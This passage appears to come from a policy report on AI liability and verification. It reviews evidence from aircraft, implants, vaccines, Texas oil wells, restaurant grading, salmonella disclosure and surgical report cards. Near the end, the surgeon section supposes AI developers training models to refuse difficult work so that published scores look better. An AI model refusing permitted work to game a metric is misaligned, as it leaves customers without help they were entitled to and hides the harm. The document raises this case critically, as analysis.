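Galasso and Luo also describe a simple model of a firm that sells one product and can try to develop a replacement. A product that earns b before liability and injures someone with probability r has an expected profit of

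b − rH

where H is the expected cost of liability for each injury. Research that succeeds with probability x costs x²/2, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The firm does best by choosing

x = profit from the new product − profit from the old one

Suppose each product earns $500,000 before liability. The old one has a 30 per cent chance of injuring someone and the new one a 10 per cent chance. If the firm can also stop selling a product that loses money, the formula gives these results:

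| Liability cost per injury | Profit from old product | Profit from new product | Chance that the firm develops the new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0% |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $400,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | None (withdrawn) | $300,000 | 30% |
| $3 million | None (withdrawn) | $200,000 | 20% |
| $5 million | None (withdrawn) | $0 | 0% |

Moderate liability makes the old product less profitable, so the firm does more research to replace it. Once liability is high enough for the firm to withdraw the old product, any further increase only reduces what the replacement would earn. As liability increases, research therefore rises and then falls, as it did in Viscusi and Moore's data.

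In the model, however, any increase in liability makes the firm less likely to develop a new product that is more dangerous than the old one. Many AI products fit this description. An agent that can move money, for example, creates risks that a chatbot explaining how to move money does not.

The main doubt about Viscusi and Moore's finding is the direction of causation. Firms that do a lot of research also launch more untried products, which insurers may charge more to cover. The data also include research unrelated to safety. Because the study covers only large firms, it cannot show whether liability drove small firms out of the market.

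### Small aircraft

According to *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), the liability expenses of American makers of small private aircraft grew by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. The paper concludes that this increase cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994.

Aircraft makers were especially exposed to liability because their products last for decades. Before 1994, someone injured in a 40-year-old aircraft could still sue the company that built it. If each aircraft in service cost its maker $2,000 a year in expected claims, one that flew for 40 years would add $80,000 to the maker's costs.

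The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended makers' liability for aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. In the example, this would cut the cost from $80,000 to $36,000. Makers' liability ended immediately for about 65 per cent of the aircraft in this category, according to an early draft by Helland and Tabarrok (2008). They cite a government report that a typical maker faced up to 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001.

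The biggest companies were among those that had stopped making small aircraft. Helland and Tabarrok report that Cessna and Beech stopped because of liability and started again soon after the law passed. Piper, which had gone bankrupt, returned as New Piper in 1995. Industry-wide production rose substantially.

This sequence suggests that very high liability can drive out large firms as well as small ones. An established maker could face claims over every aircraft it had ever sold, a burden that newcomers did not have. But other factors also affected sales. The early 1980s brought a deep recession and high interest rates, buyers could choose from a huge stock of used aircraft, and the American economy grew strongly after 1994.

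#### What happened to accidents?

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, use the 18-year limit to study how owners and pilots respond when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. Aircraft of the same model reach the limit in different years, long after the manufacturer settled the design, so a change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

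Accidents became less likely once the aircraft maker's liability ended. Tabarrok puts the fall at about 13.6 per cent in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Much of it came from modest reductions in flying. Owners also made fewer night flights, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. A cruder calculation in the 2008 draft suggested a fall of 38 per cent, so the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

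Nelson and Drews find that liability also made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new aircraft. Owners kept their old planes longer, and the ageing fleet increased the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers switched to homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often and kill more people.

Helland and Tabarrok's evidence supports the concern that compensation makes users less careful, as with the surgeon who stops checking AI advice when the developer is liable. It does not show whether the threat of lawsuits led makers to design safer aircraft, because the study holds the design constant and makers remained liable for the first 18 years of each new aircraft's life.

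AI has close counterparts to the old and homebuilt aircraft. If liability raised the price of the newest coding agent, a software company might keep an older one that makes more mistakes, or run a free open-weight model without anyone monitoring it. Continued use of old versions is probably a smaller problem for AI, since developers can retire those that run on their own computers, whereas Cessna could not recall every aircraft it had sold since 1927.

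### Medical implants and their suppliers

Liability can also affect a market through companies that supply only a small part of the final product. In the 1980s, Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants, which the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Widespread problems with the implants emerged late in the decade, and many lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy in 1990.

Patients then sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied a raw material for the implants. DuPont won every case, but Galasso and Luo report that this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. The company had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. Fearing similar lawsuits, many other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

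Galasso and Luo measured the effect on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers did not face the same risk. They left out the types of implant involved in the lawsuits. Patenting in both groups had risen in parallel before 1990. In the five years after Vitek's bankruptcy, implant patents fell substantially compared with the others, and the gap widened over time. Galasso and Luo attribute the fall mainly to device makers' fear of being unable to buy materials.

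Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which shields suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they do not help to design, make, test or distribute the implants. The fall in patenting is good evidence of the problem Congress wanted to solve, but it does not show how well the law solved it, because Galasso and Luo's five-year comparison ends before 1998.

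The study also leaves the effects on safety and concentration uncertain. Patents measure invention, and some of the missing inventions might have been dangerous. A fall in patents also does not show how many device makers left the market. The shortage might have hurt small makers most, because a large maker could have kept its suppliers by promising to pay their legal costs, which a start-up could not afford to do.

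A developer could abandon risky AI uses for the same reason. Suppose a start-up pays $2,400 a year to use a general-purpose model in an app that advises patients. If the app brings a 1 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit that costs the developer $1 million to defend, the developer's expected legal costs are $10,000 a year, so it would lose money on this customer even if it won every case. The developer might ban medical uses in its standard terms and make exceptions only for hospital groups that pay millions of dollars.

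#### When doctors are liable

Liability seems to have encouraged medical research when doctors rather than suppliers faced it. Between 1985 and 2005, many American states capped the damages that patients could win from doctors for harms such as pain and suffering. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that a state's cap was associated with a 15 per cent fall in patents for medical devices.

The fall was largest in the fields where patients sued doctors most often, probably because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits wanted fewer devices for monitoring patients or preventing mistakes. But the number of highest-quality patents did not fall, so the loss to patients may have been smaller than the 15 per cent fall suggests.

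This is some of the best evidence that making deployers liable can lead other companies to invest more in reliability. A hospital that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to buy software that catches them. The company selling that software doesn't have to be the AI system's developer, so the extra demand could help new firms enter the market.

The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* describes research finding that device makers introduced new products much more slowly after being sued. But those products had fewer and less severe reported problems than their earlier ones, and the companies seemed to put more resources into safety technology. Companies with unusually bad products are more likely to be sued, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

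### Childhood vaccines

Liability can reduce the use of a product that benefits people who never buy it, such as a vaccine. An immunised child is less likely to infect others, but the vaccine maker earns nothing from protecting them. If liability raises the price and some parents decide against the vaccine, people well beyond their families can be harmed.

*Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) studies the period when American courts expanded manufacturers' liability. Prices rose, and some companies stopped making childhood vaccines. One estimate, covering the polio and DTP (diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough) vaccines, is that about 1 million fewer children were properly immunised by 1985 because of the change in liability.

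In 1986, Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. It moved most claims from the courts to a public fund, which compensates injured children without requiring them to prove that the maker was careless. A tax on each dose pays for the fund.

The vaccine company Lederle cut its list price for DTP from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41 after the change, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Lederle's representative attributed every cut to the decline in lawsuits and the new fund. But buyers also had to pay a new tax of $4.56 a dose to cover injuries, which brought the total to $9.97, so they saved only $1.43 a dose, or 13 per cent.

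A vaccine maker can plan for a predictable tax more easily than for a lawsuit that could cost more than a year's sales. The tax also keeps the cost of injuries in the vaccine's price. However, a flat tax doesn't reward a maker for making its vaccine safer than a rival's, so the scheme relies on regulators to push makers to improve safety.

Liability may not be the main reason that companies stopped making vaccines. Vaccines were a small business compared with other drugs, public programmes bought many doses at a discount, and factories had to meet strict safety rules whatever their output. The fixed costs of meeting those rules could alone leave room for only a few makers. The National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) noted that few people had tried to measure how much liability deterred production.

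Lederle's account is also weak evidence because the company benefited from the scheme and wanted it to continue. Its representative warned that the old liability problems could return if the scheme faltered. Limiting liability may have kept some makers in the market, but decades after the reform, a few large companies still made most of America's childhood vaccines.

### Oil wells in Texas

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that making firms able to pay for harm changes both their safety and the structure of their industry. Oil companies have to plug wells with cement when they finish using them, because unplugged wells can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. But a company that goes bankrupt can leave its wells unplugged, and the state then has to deal with these "orphan wells".

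Texas made this harder in June 2001 by passing a law that required all oil and gas companies to provide a bond, an insurer's promise to pay if the company does not. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers set the price partly according to each company's finances and safety record. Companies with few assets or poor records therefore had to pay more, improve or close.

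Each company needed a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months and companies could not change them, so Boomhower could compare similar companies in the same month, some with the new requirement and some still without it.

#### Which companies left

The requirement raised the share of companies leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points in its first year, so a few hundred more companies left than usual. Nearly all of the increase came from smaller companies. The following table uses figures from Boomhower's online appendix and divides companies into five equal groups by size. Each year runs from March to the following February.

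| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 | Extra exits in 2002, compared with Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% | 24.8 points |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% | 13.7 points |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 10.8 points |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% | 2.2 points |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% | −2.7 points |

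Louisiana did not introduce the requirement, so the comparison with it helps rule out a change in the oil price or the national economy as the cause. The figures for individual groups are rough because Louisiana had far fewer companies. The differences for the two largest groups are too small to distinguish from zero.

Many small companies sold their wells before the requirement applied to them. Among the smallest 60 per cent of companies, 15.6 per cent of leases (the areas where a company has the right to drill) changed hands that year, compared with 9 per cent in the years before and after. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 per cent. Most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records, and some of the most expensive production stopped.

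Boomhower explains these sales with a model in which some companies have cheap equipment and low fixed costs, and others have more expensive equipment that extracts more oil. The companies with cheap equipment have less to lose, so they can ignore more of the damage they might cause. This helps them outbid better-equipped companies for some good wells and lets them operate poor wells that are not worth the environmental risk. Requiring every company to insure shrinks both advantages.

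The law left fewer companies in the market, but concentration as measured by the Herfindahl index probably barely changed. Before the law, the smallest 80 per cent of companies, about 6,600 of them, had a combined annual revenue of at most about $2.3 billion, roughly the same as the largest company alone. The law drove out only a few hundred of these companies. This matches the earlier two-firm example, in which liability mainly threatens the smallest developers.

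#### What happened to the environment

Safety improved on all three of Boomhower's measures:

- **Orphan wells:** companies that left the industry had been abandoning about 16 wells a month in total, and this fell to about 3. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent.
- **Water pollution rules:** violations fell by about a quarter, mostly because of smaller companies.
- **Blowouts:** uncontrolled releases of oil or gas fell by 69 per cent for each active drilling rig. Compared with Louisiana, they fell by 51 per cent.

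Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well causes $119,900 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. At that rate, preventing 13 orphan wells a month would be worth about $19 million a year. The damage figure leaves out explosions and the effect of rusting equipment on nearby landowners, but it relies on uncertain estimates of how often old wells contaminate water.

Better practices explain only part of the improvement. The small companies with the worst records were the most likely to leave, so the average company would have become safer even if the remaining companies had changed nothing. This is a problem for a policymaker who wants both reliable products and many small firms, because the law worked partly by driving out some small firms.

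The evidence on exits and orphan wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts and violations, which comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the law passed. Something else could have contributed to those changes. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes. The orphan-well figures are also incomplete, because the state removes wells from its list after plugging them. That would distort the result only if Texas had treated wells from before and after the law differently.

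#### The problem did not go away

The bonds were too small to cover the clean-up of all the wells that companies abandoned. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that they covered one-sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. The state expected to pay $303 million to clean up the 6,000 abandoned wells then on its list, or about $50,000 each. The Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025) describes abandoned wells as a growing problem that still costs taxpayers tens of millions of dollars.

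Companies can still sell an old well to a weaker company before it has to be plugged. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that American wells with low revenue often change hands and are especially likely to go to companies with low revenue. These wells then produce similar amounts of oil and gas, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. So even a law that greatly reduces the judgment-proof problem may leave profitable ways around it.

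The Texas law changed who could pay for harm rather than who was responsible for it, so it is better evidence for compulsory insurance than for strict liability alone. Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require each developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout notes that conclusions from economic theory conflict on which works better, depending on whether a firm has more control over the chance of an accident or over its size.

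### When liability creates more small firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, found that rising liability can increase the number of small firms in an industry. They examined dangers such as cancer-causing chemicals, which may not make workers ill until decades after exposure. A large company can avoid the eventual claims by paying a small one to do the dangerous work, because the small company may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

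Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms across the American economy from 1967 to 1980, when courts were making companies more liable. In a later chapter, they link the changes in liability to substantial changes in the rate at which small firms entered risky industries. They conclude that large firms may have been spinning off dangerous work on a significant scale.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts a 1973 case that shows how little a victim might recover. Allied Chemical, a large company, hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

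Alberini and Austin tested whether this behaviour was common by studying toxic spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up polluted sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After adjusting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, an effect that a simple comparison misses.

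They also found signs that large companies were passing risky work to smaller ones. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* casts more doubt on whether this increased the number of small firms. It finds that small firms may have come to specialise in riskier work without necessarily growing in number. If so, Ringleb and Wiggins may have been right that dangerous work moved to small firms, but wrong that this led to more small firms in the industry.

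Their original evidence is also hard to interpret because small firms entered many American industries in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to liability, including new technology and cheaper imports that hurt large manufacturers. A study of the whole economy has to separate those changes from the effect of the law. Boomhower could do this more easily because one rule took effect for otherwise similar companies in different months.

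The two studies may both be right, because the legal changes differed. In the cases Ringleb and Wiggins studied, liability increased but small firms could still escape it through bankruptcy, so having few assets became more of an advantage. The Texas law reduced that advantage by making liability harder to escape. An AI liability law without an insurance requirement could therefore encourage developers to leave dangerous uses to small deployers. If the law also required insurance, it could drive many of those deployers out of business.

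### Which industries most resemble AI?

The industries with the best evidence are not always the most similar to AI. The table compares them with AI developers on three features that affect how liability works.

| Industry | Who suffers most of the harm | Fixed costs | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Customers and outsiders, often many at once | High | A few developers supply many kinds of deployer |
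| Medical implants | Patients, who buy nothing from the material's supplier | High for each new device | A few suppliers serve many device makers |
| Childhood vaccines | A few of the children who receive them | High | A few makers sell through doctors and public programmes |
| Small aircraft | Pilots and passengers | High for each new design | The maker and the pilot share control |
| Oil wells | Neighbours and taxpayers | Low for small operators | One company usually controls the well |

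**Medical implants** are the closest match to AI. Galasso and Luo compare AI with polymers because both are general-purpose technologies with many uses. Like DuPont, an AI developer may earn little from a use that could bring a very expensive lawsuit. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it could leave the market at almost no cost. An AI developer would not stop selling its main model, but it could easily refuse particular customers or uses.

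**Childhood vaccines** come second because their high fixed costs leave room for only a few makers, and one faulty product can harm many people at once. Like chatbots that give free medical information, they mostly benefit people other than their developers. But regulators test vaccines far more thoroughly than they test AI models, so removing developers' liability would leave a much larger gap in safety for AI than for vaccines.

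**Small aircraft** rank third. They cost a lot to design, and both the maker and the user can prevent accidents. Their long lives make them less similar to AI models, which developers often replace within a year or two. But a model's output can last much longer than the model. A security flaw in a checkout page might remain for ten years after the developer retires the agent that wrote the page. Lawmakers might therefore need to decide how long a developer remains liable for its models' work.

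**Oil wells** are the least similar of the four cases to the largest AI developers, although Boomhower's study of them is the most convincing. A small driller has no expensive research to fund and supplies no other firms. Accidents at different wells are mostly independent, so a company with many wells can use income from the safe ones to pay for damage at the others. An AI developer cannot rely on this if one flaw affects all its customers on the same day.

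The harm from oil wells falls mostly on outsiders, as it does on the shoppers in the checkout case, and small drillers resemble small AI deployers. The three-person company selling a booking assistant to dentists has little to lose in a lawsuit, as did many of the companies that left the Texas oil industry. But insurers in Texas could look up each driller's history of violations and charge the worst ones more. Most companies that use AI have no comparable public record, so insurers might charge careful and careless ones the same price and drive out both.

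## Evidence on public verification from food, software, medicine and nuclear power

Insurers in Texas could charge careless drillers more because the state kept a record of their violations. Customers and rivals can use public records too. Public verification could lower concentration by helping small or new developers learn how to make their systems reliable. It may also push existing developers to improve, even if their rivals learn nothing from it.

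Most of the evidence concerns this last effect. Inspectors scored restaurants, slaughterhouses and hospitals before anyone published the scores, so researchers can measure what changed when the public saw them. There is much less evidence on shared knowledge and on entry, and it comes from different industries.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

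*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) follows 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and estimates that compulsory hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A-grade restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one) and by 0.7 per cent at B-grade restaurants, and fell by 1 per cent at C-grade ones.

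The raw scores exaggerate the improvement. The average rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 in late 1998, but in July 1997 the county stopped letting inspectors deduct points for their overall impression. Jin and Leslie estimate that this change alone added about 8 points, presumably without improving hygiene. AI verifiers will probably change their tests often as models improve. Unless they run the old and new tests side by side for a while, nobody will be able to tell whether scores rose because the models improved or because the tests got easier.

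Restaurants seem to have improved rather than closed. Jin and Leslie's result hardly changed when they excluded restaurants that stopped paying sales tax in 1998, a rough sign of closure. The Texas insurance requirement, by contrast, improved safety partly by driving out small companies with poor records.

#### Did fewer people fall ill?

Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more lenient, since a B now cost a restaurant money. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning, which inspectors cannot alter. After the cards arrived, admissions in Los Angeles fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

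This finding became one of the best-known in favour of publishing information about quality. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials and commentators cited the finding in 61 per cent of the adoption debates the paper identified.

But Ho and colleagues found another explanation for the fall. Southern California had just suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. As the outbreak ended, illness fell across the region, including in places that had not changed their restaurant grading. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades at all:

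| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie's data covered only 1995 to 1999 and missed the peak of the outbreak. They also compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, though the outbreak had not affected the north. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced the cards, and found the same apparent benefit there. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected the statistical model, the benefit disappeared.

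In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had clearly fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in that region too. Public verification is supposed to produce this kind of spillover. For example, a restaurant chain might have adopted its Los Angeles kitchen routines in San Diego.

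Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider a spillover unlikely. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness had been falling since 1994. A spillover should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere, because inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, but the supposed effect appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. Their argument seems convincing, and the outbreak is a much simpler explanation.

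Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the fall in illness was the main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens, so without it, lenient marking could explain some of the rise in scores. It could also explain some of the later growth in the share of restaurants with an A, which the Transparency Policy Project reports rose from 58 per cent at the start of the programme to 83 per cent by 2003. The revenue finding is more secure because it comes from tax records rather than from inspectors.

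The Los Angeles restaurant grades are therefore good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, but weaker evidence that sellers then improve. To avoid this uncertainty, a study of AI verification would need a measure of harm that neither developers nor verifiers control, such as the number of stolen cards that banks trace to each shop's checkout page.

#### Where customers see the score

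A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window reaches diners as they choose where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) tested whether the same information affects diners' choices online, by adding San Francisco's hygiene scores to the review site Yelp. An earlier summary of *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that purchase intentions fell by 12 per cent at restaurants with low scores, compared with those with higher scores. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one.

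The city had already collected these scores, so the change came from displaying them where people would see them. If a chatbot often misreads leases, a warning about this beside its answer would probably help the café owner who asks about her lease more than a 60-page audit summary on the developer's website.

The Los Angeles rule also partly tests voluntary publication, because some cities in the county took months to make the cards compulsory. Scores still rose by 3.25 points where restaurants could choose whether to display the cards. However, those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, so Jin and Leslie do not treat the rise as strong evidence for voluntary disclosure.

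Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant inspection grades voluntary in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a posted grade. Bad grades were missing, but so were those of some of the cleanest restaurants, perhaps because these restaurants thought their reputation was enough. The most famous AI developers could likewise skip a voluntary seal and leave it to lesser-known ones.

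Reputation also gives large companies an advantage that public grades might reduce. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gives a restaurant a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tend to rely on other branches' efforts. Grade cards improved hygiene significantly even with these incentives in place. An A grade lets an independent restaurant show customers that it is clean, which previously only a brand name could suggest. But neither study measured whether independent restaurants took sales from chains, so this is only indirect evidence about concentration.

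### Naming chicken slaughterhouses

Diners can easily switch restaurants, but a business that has built a product on one AI model may find it harder to switch models. Chicken slaughterhouses are a closer comparison in this respect, because they sell mainly to other companies, often under contract.

The United States Department of Agriculture tests chicken carcasses for salmonella in sets of 51. During most of the 2000s, a slaughterhouse passed if no more than 12 tested positive. The department could do little to those that failed. In 2001 a court ruled that it could not shut a plant down because of poor salmonella results. The department turned to publicity instead, in stages:

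- **2003–04:** It proposed publishing each plant's results but withdrew the idea. It then announced closer oversight of the worst plants.
- **2006:** It divided plants into three categories and warned that it would favour publication unless 90 per cent of them reached the best one, which allowed at most 6 positive samples out of 51.
- **2008:** It began to publish the names of chicken plants outside the best category.

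Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (2020), studied 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. The average share of positive samples stayed at about 12 per cent until 2006 and then fell to between 5 and 7 per cent. Most of the fall came before the department named any plants. Ollinger and Bovay associate the 2006 warning with a drop of 6 to 10 percentage points and the naming with a further 3 to 5 points.

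These estimates add up to more than the fall in the raw data because the model assumes that contamination would otherwise have kept rising by about 0.6 to 1 point a year. If contamination would have levelled off anyway, the true effects were smaller.

Plants with different records responded to different kinds of pressure. The table gives estimated changes in the share of positive samples, in percentage points, from the simpler version of Ollinger and Bovay's model:

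| Plant's record before 2004 | After closer oversight | After the threat to publish | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +5.9 | −6.7 | −4.0 |
| Intermediate | −1.0 | −7.9 | −6.2 |
| Poor | −5.1 | −6.7 | +0.1 |

Publicly naming plants seems to have had no effect on those with the worst records. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that these plants sold to less demanding buyers, who cared more about price or other qualities. Closer oversight, aimed at poor performers, did more to improve them. Publishing failure rates might likewise do little to improve an AI developer whose customers want the cheapest model.

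The figures in the column for closer oversight are less reliable than they look because Ollinger and Bovay sorted the plants by their results before 2004, and some plants with good results had probably been lucky. Lucky plants would tend to do worse afterwards, and unlucky ones better, even if the department had done nothing.

The main doubt about the study is its lack of a proper comparison group, because the new policy covered almost every chicken plant in the country at once. Contamination in pork and ground beef did not change in response to the department's announcements, which suggests that the threat to name chicken plants mattered. But Ollinger and Bovay warn that those industries use different technology and were already on different trends. In the 2006 announcement, the department also promised to share more genetic data on salmonella, which could make it easier to trace an outbreak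 to a particular plant and sue its owner. Ollinger and Bovay think this made little difference, since such testing was already widespread.

*Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) describes a similar correlation over a longer period, from 2006 to 2014. If the threat of publication did cause much of the improvement, a government could make AI developers more careful by announcing a publication date well in advance. The announcement would have to be credible, though, since the vague proposal of 2003 brought no general improvement.

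### Publishing software flaws

Published information about software often concerns a particular fault, so it is closer to the reliability knowledge that a rival could use. A researcher who discovers a security flaw can tell only the company that makes the software (the vendor) or make the flaw public. Publication pressures the vendor to release a repair, called a patch, but it also shows criminals where to attack.

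*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT, an organisation that coordinates responses to security flaws. It found that publishing a flaw multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If a vendor's chance of patching a flaw rose from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent a day, for example, the time needed for an even chance of a patch would fall from 69 days to 27.

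The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, used data from Arora and colleagues to plot how long software flaws went unpatched. The plot seems to contradict the common belief that publishing flaws speeds up repairs. One possible reason is that researchers keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. Published flaws could then take longer to repair on average than private ones, even if publication sped up each repair. The estimate by Arora and colleagues therefore depends on how well their model adjusts for severity and other differences between flaws.

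Publishing a way to exploit a software flaw is riskier than publishing a description of it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and Cyentia's analysis of 473 flaws. It found that releasing attack code before a patch was available gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem more urgently. The analysis covers only flaws with publicly known exploits, so it cannot show how many other flaws publicity led vendors to repair in time.

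An AI verifier faces the same choice. It could report that a coding agent mishandles payment software when given very long instructions, without publishing the instructions that reliably produce a security hole in a shop's checkout page. Leaving them out would make the report safer but less useful to a rival's engineers.

These studies measure repair, not whether one vendor learns from another. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to measuring that. Different vendors' products often have the same flaw because they share code, and the study found that vendors patched a flaw faster when more of them shared it. Once one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it and look for the same flaw in other products, so the other vendors have to hurry. AI developers could face similar pressure, since different companies' models tend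 to make the same mistakes. However, faster patching shows only that vendors felt pressure, not that publication saved them any work.

### How surgeons can improve their scores by avoiding sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery so that patients could compare hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted these report cards for how ill each patient was, but doctors know things about their patients that the records leave out. A surgeon who expects a patient to do worse than the records suggest can protect her score by refusing to operate.

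Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients a year. Ninety of them have a 2 per cent chance of dying after surgery. The other ten are much sicker, with a 20 per cent chance of dying after surgery and 40 per cent with other treatment. Suppose the report card does not distinguish between the two groups.

| Surgeon's choice | Expected deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Expected deaths among all 100 patients |
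|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| Refuses the ten sickest | 1.8 | 2.0% | 5.8 |

Her published death rate falls by almost half, while two more of her patients die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in national data on elderly patients. They followed everyone at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had it, because surgeons influence who has surgery, which makes death rates among surgical patients unreliable. They compared patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with patients in states that did not.

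Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but overall, patients used more medical resources and had worse results, particularly the sickest ones. The researchers conclude that the report cards reduced social welfare, "at least in the short run".

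That qualification is the main reason to doubt that the finding applies more widely. Later, better risk adjustment could have reduced the incentive to avoid sick patients, and surgeons who did badly could have improved or stopped operating. The study therefore shows that a score can improve while the people it should protect fare worse, but it does not show that report cards are always harmful.

AI developers could do the same by training their models to refuse difficult work. Publishing the refusal rate would expose this but would not show how much harm it did. A verifier could measure the harm by copying the study's design and following every job that customers bring, including those the agent refuses. If the agent refuses to write a shop's checkout page, and the owner writes it himself and makes more mistakes than the agent would have made, the refusal has made shoppers less safe.

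#### Would a confidential score avoid the problem?

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that surgeons have less reason to avoid sick patients if the public never sees their scores, although it also cites research by Dranove and colleagues, and by Chen and Meinecke, as evidence that report cards improve quality only when they are public. If so, keeping a score private removes the reason to improve along with the reason to manipulate it. But in American nuclear power, confidential ratings seem to have worked, because companies faced strong pressure from one another.

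### What nuclear plants shared in private

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, recommended warning the operators of similar plants, but the warning did not reach them. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

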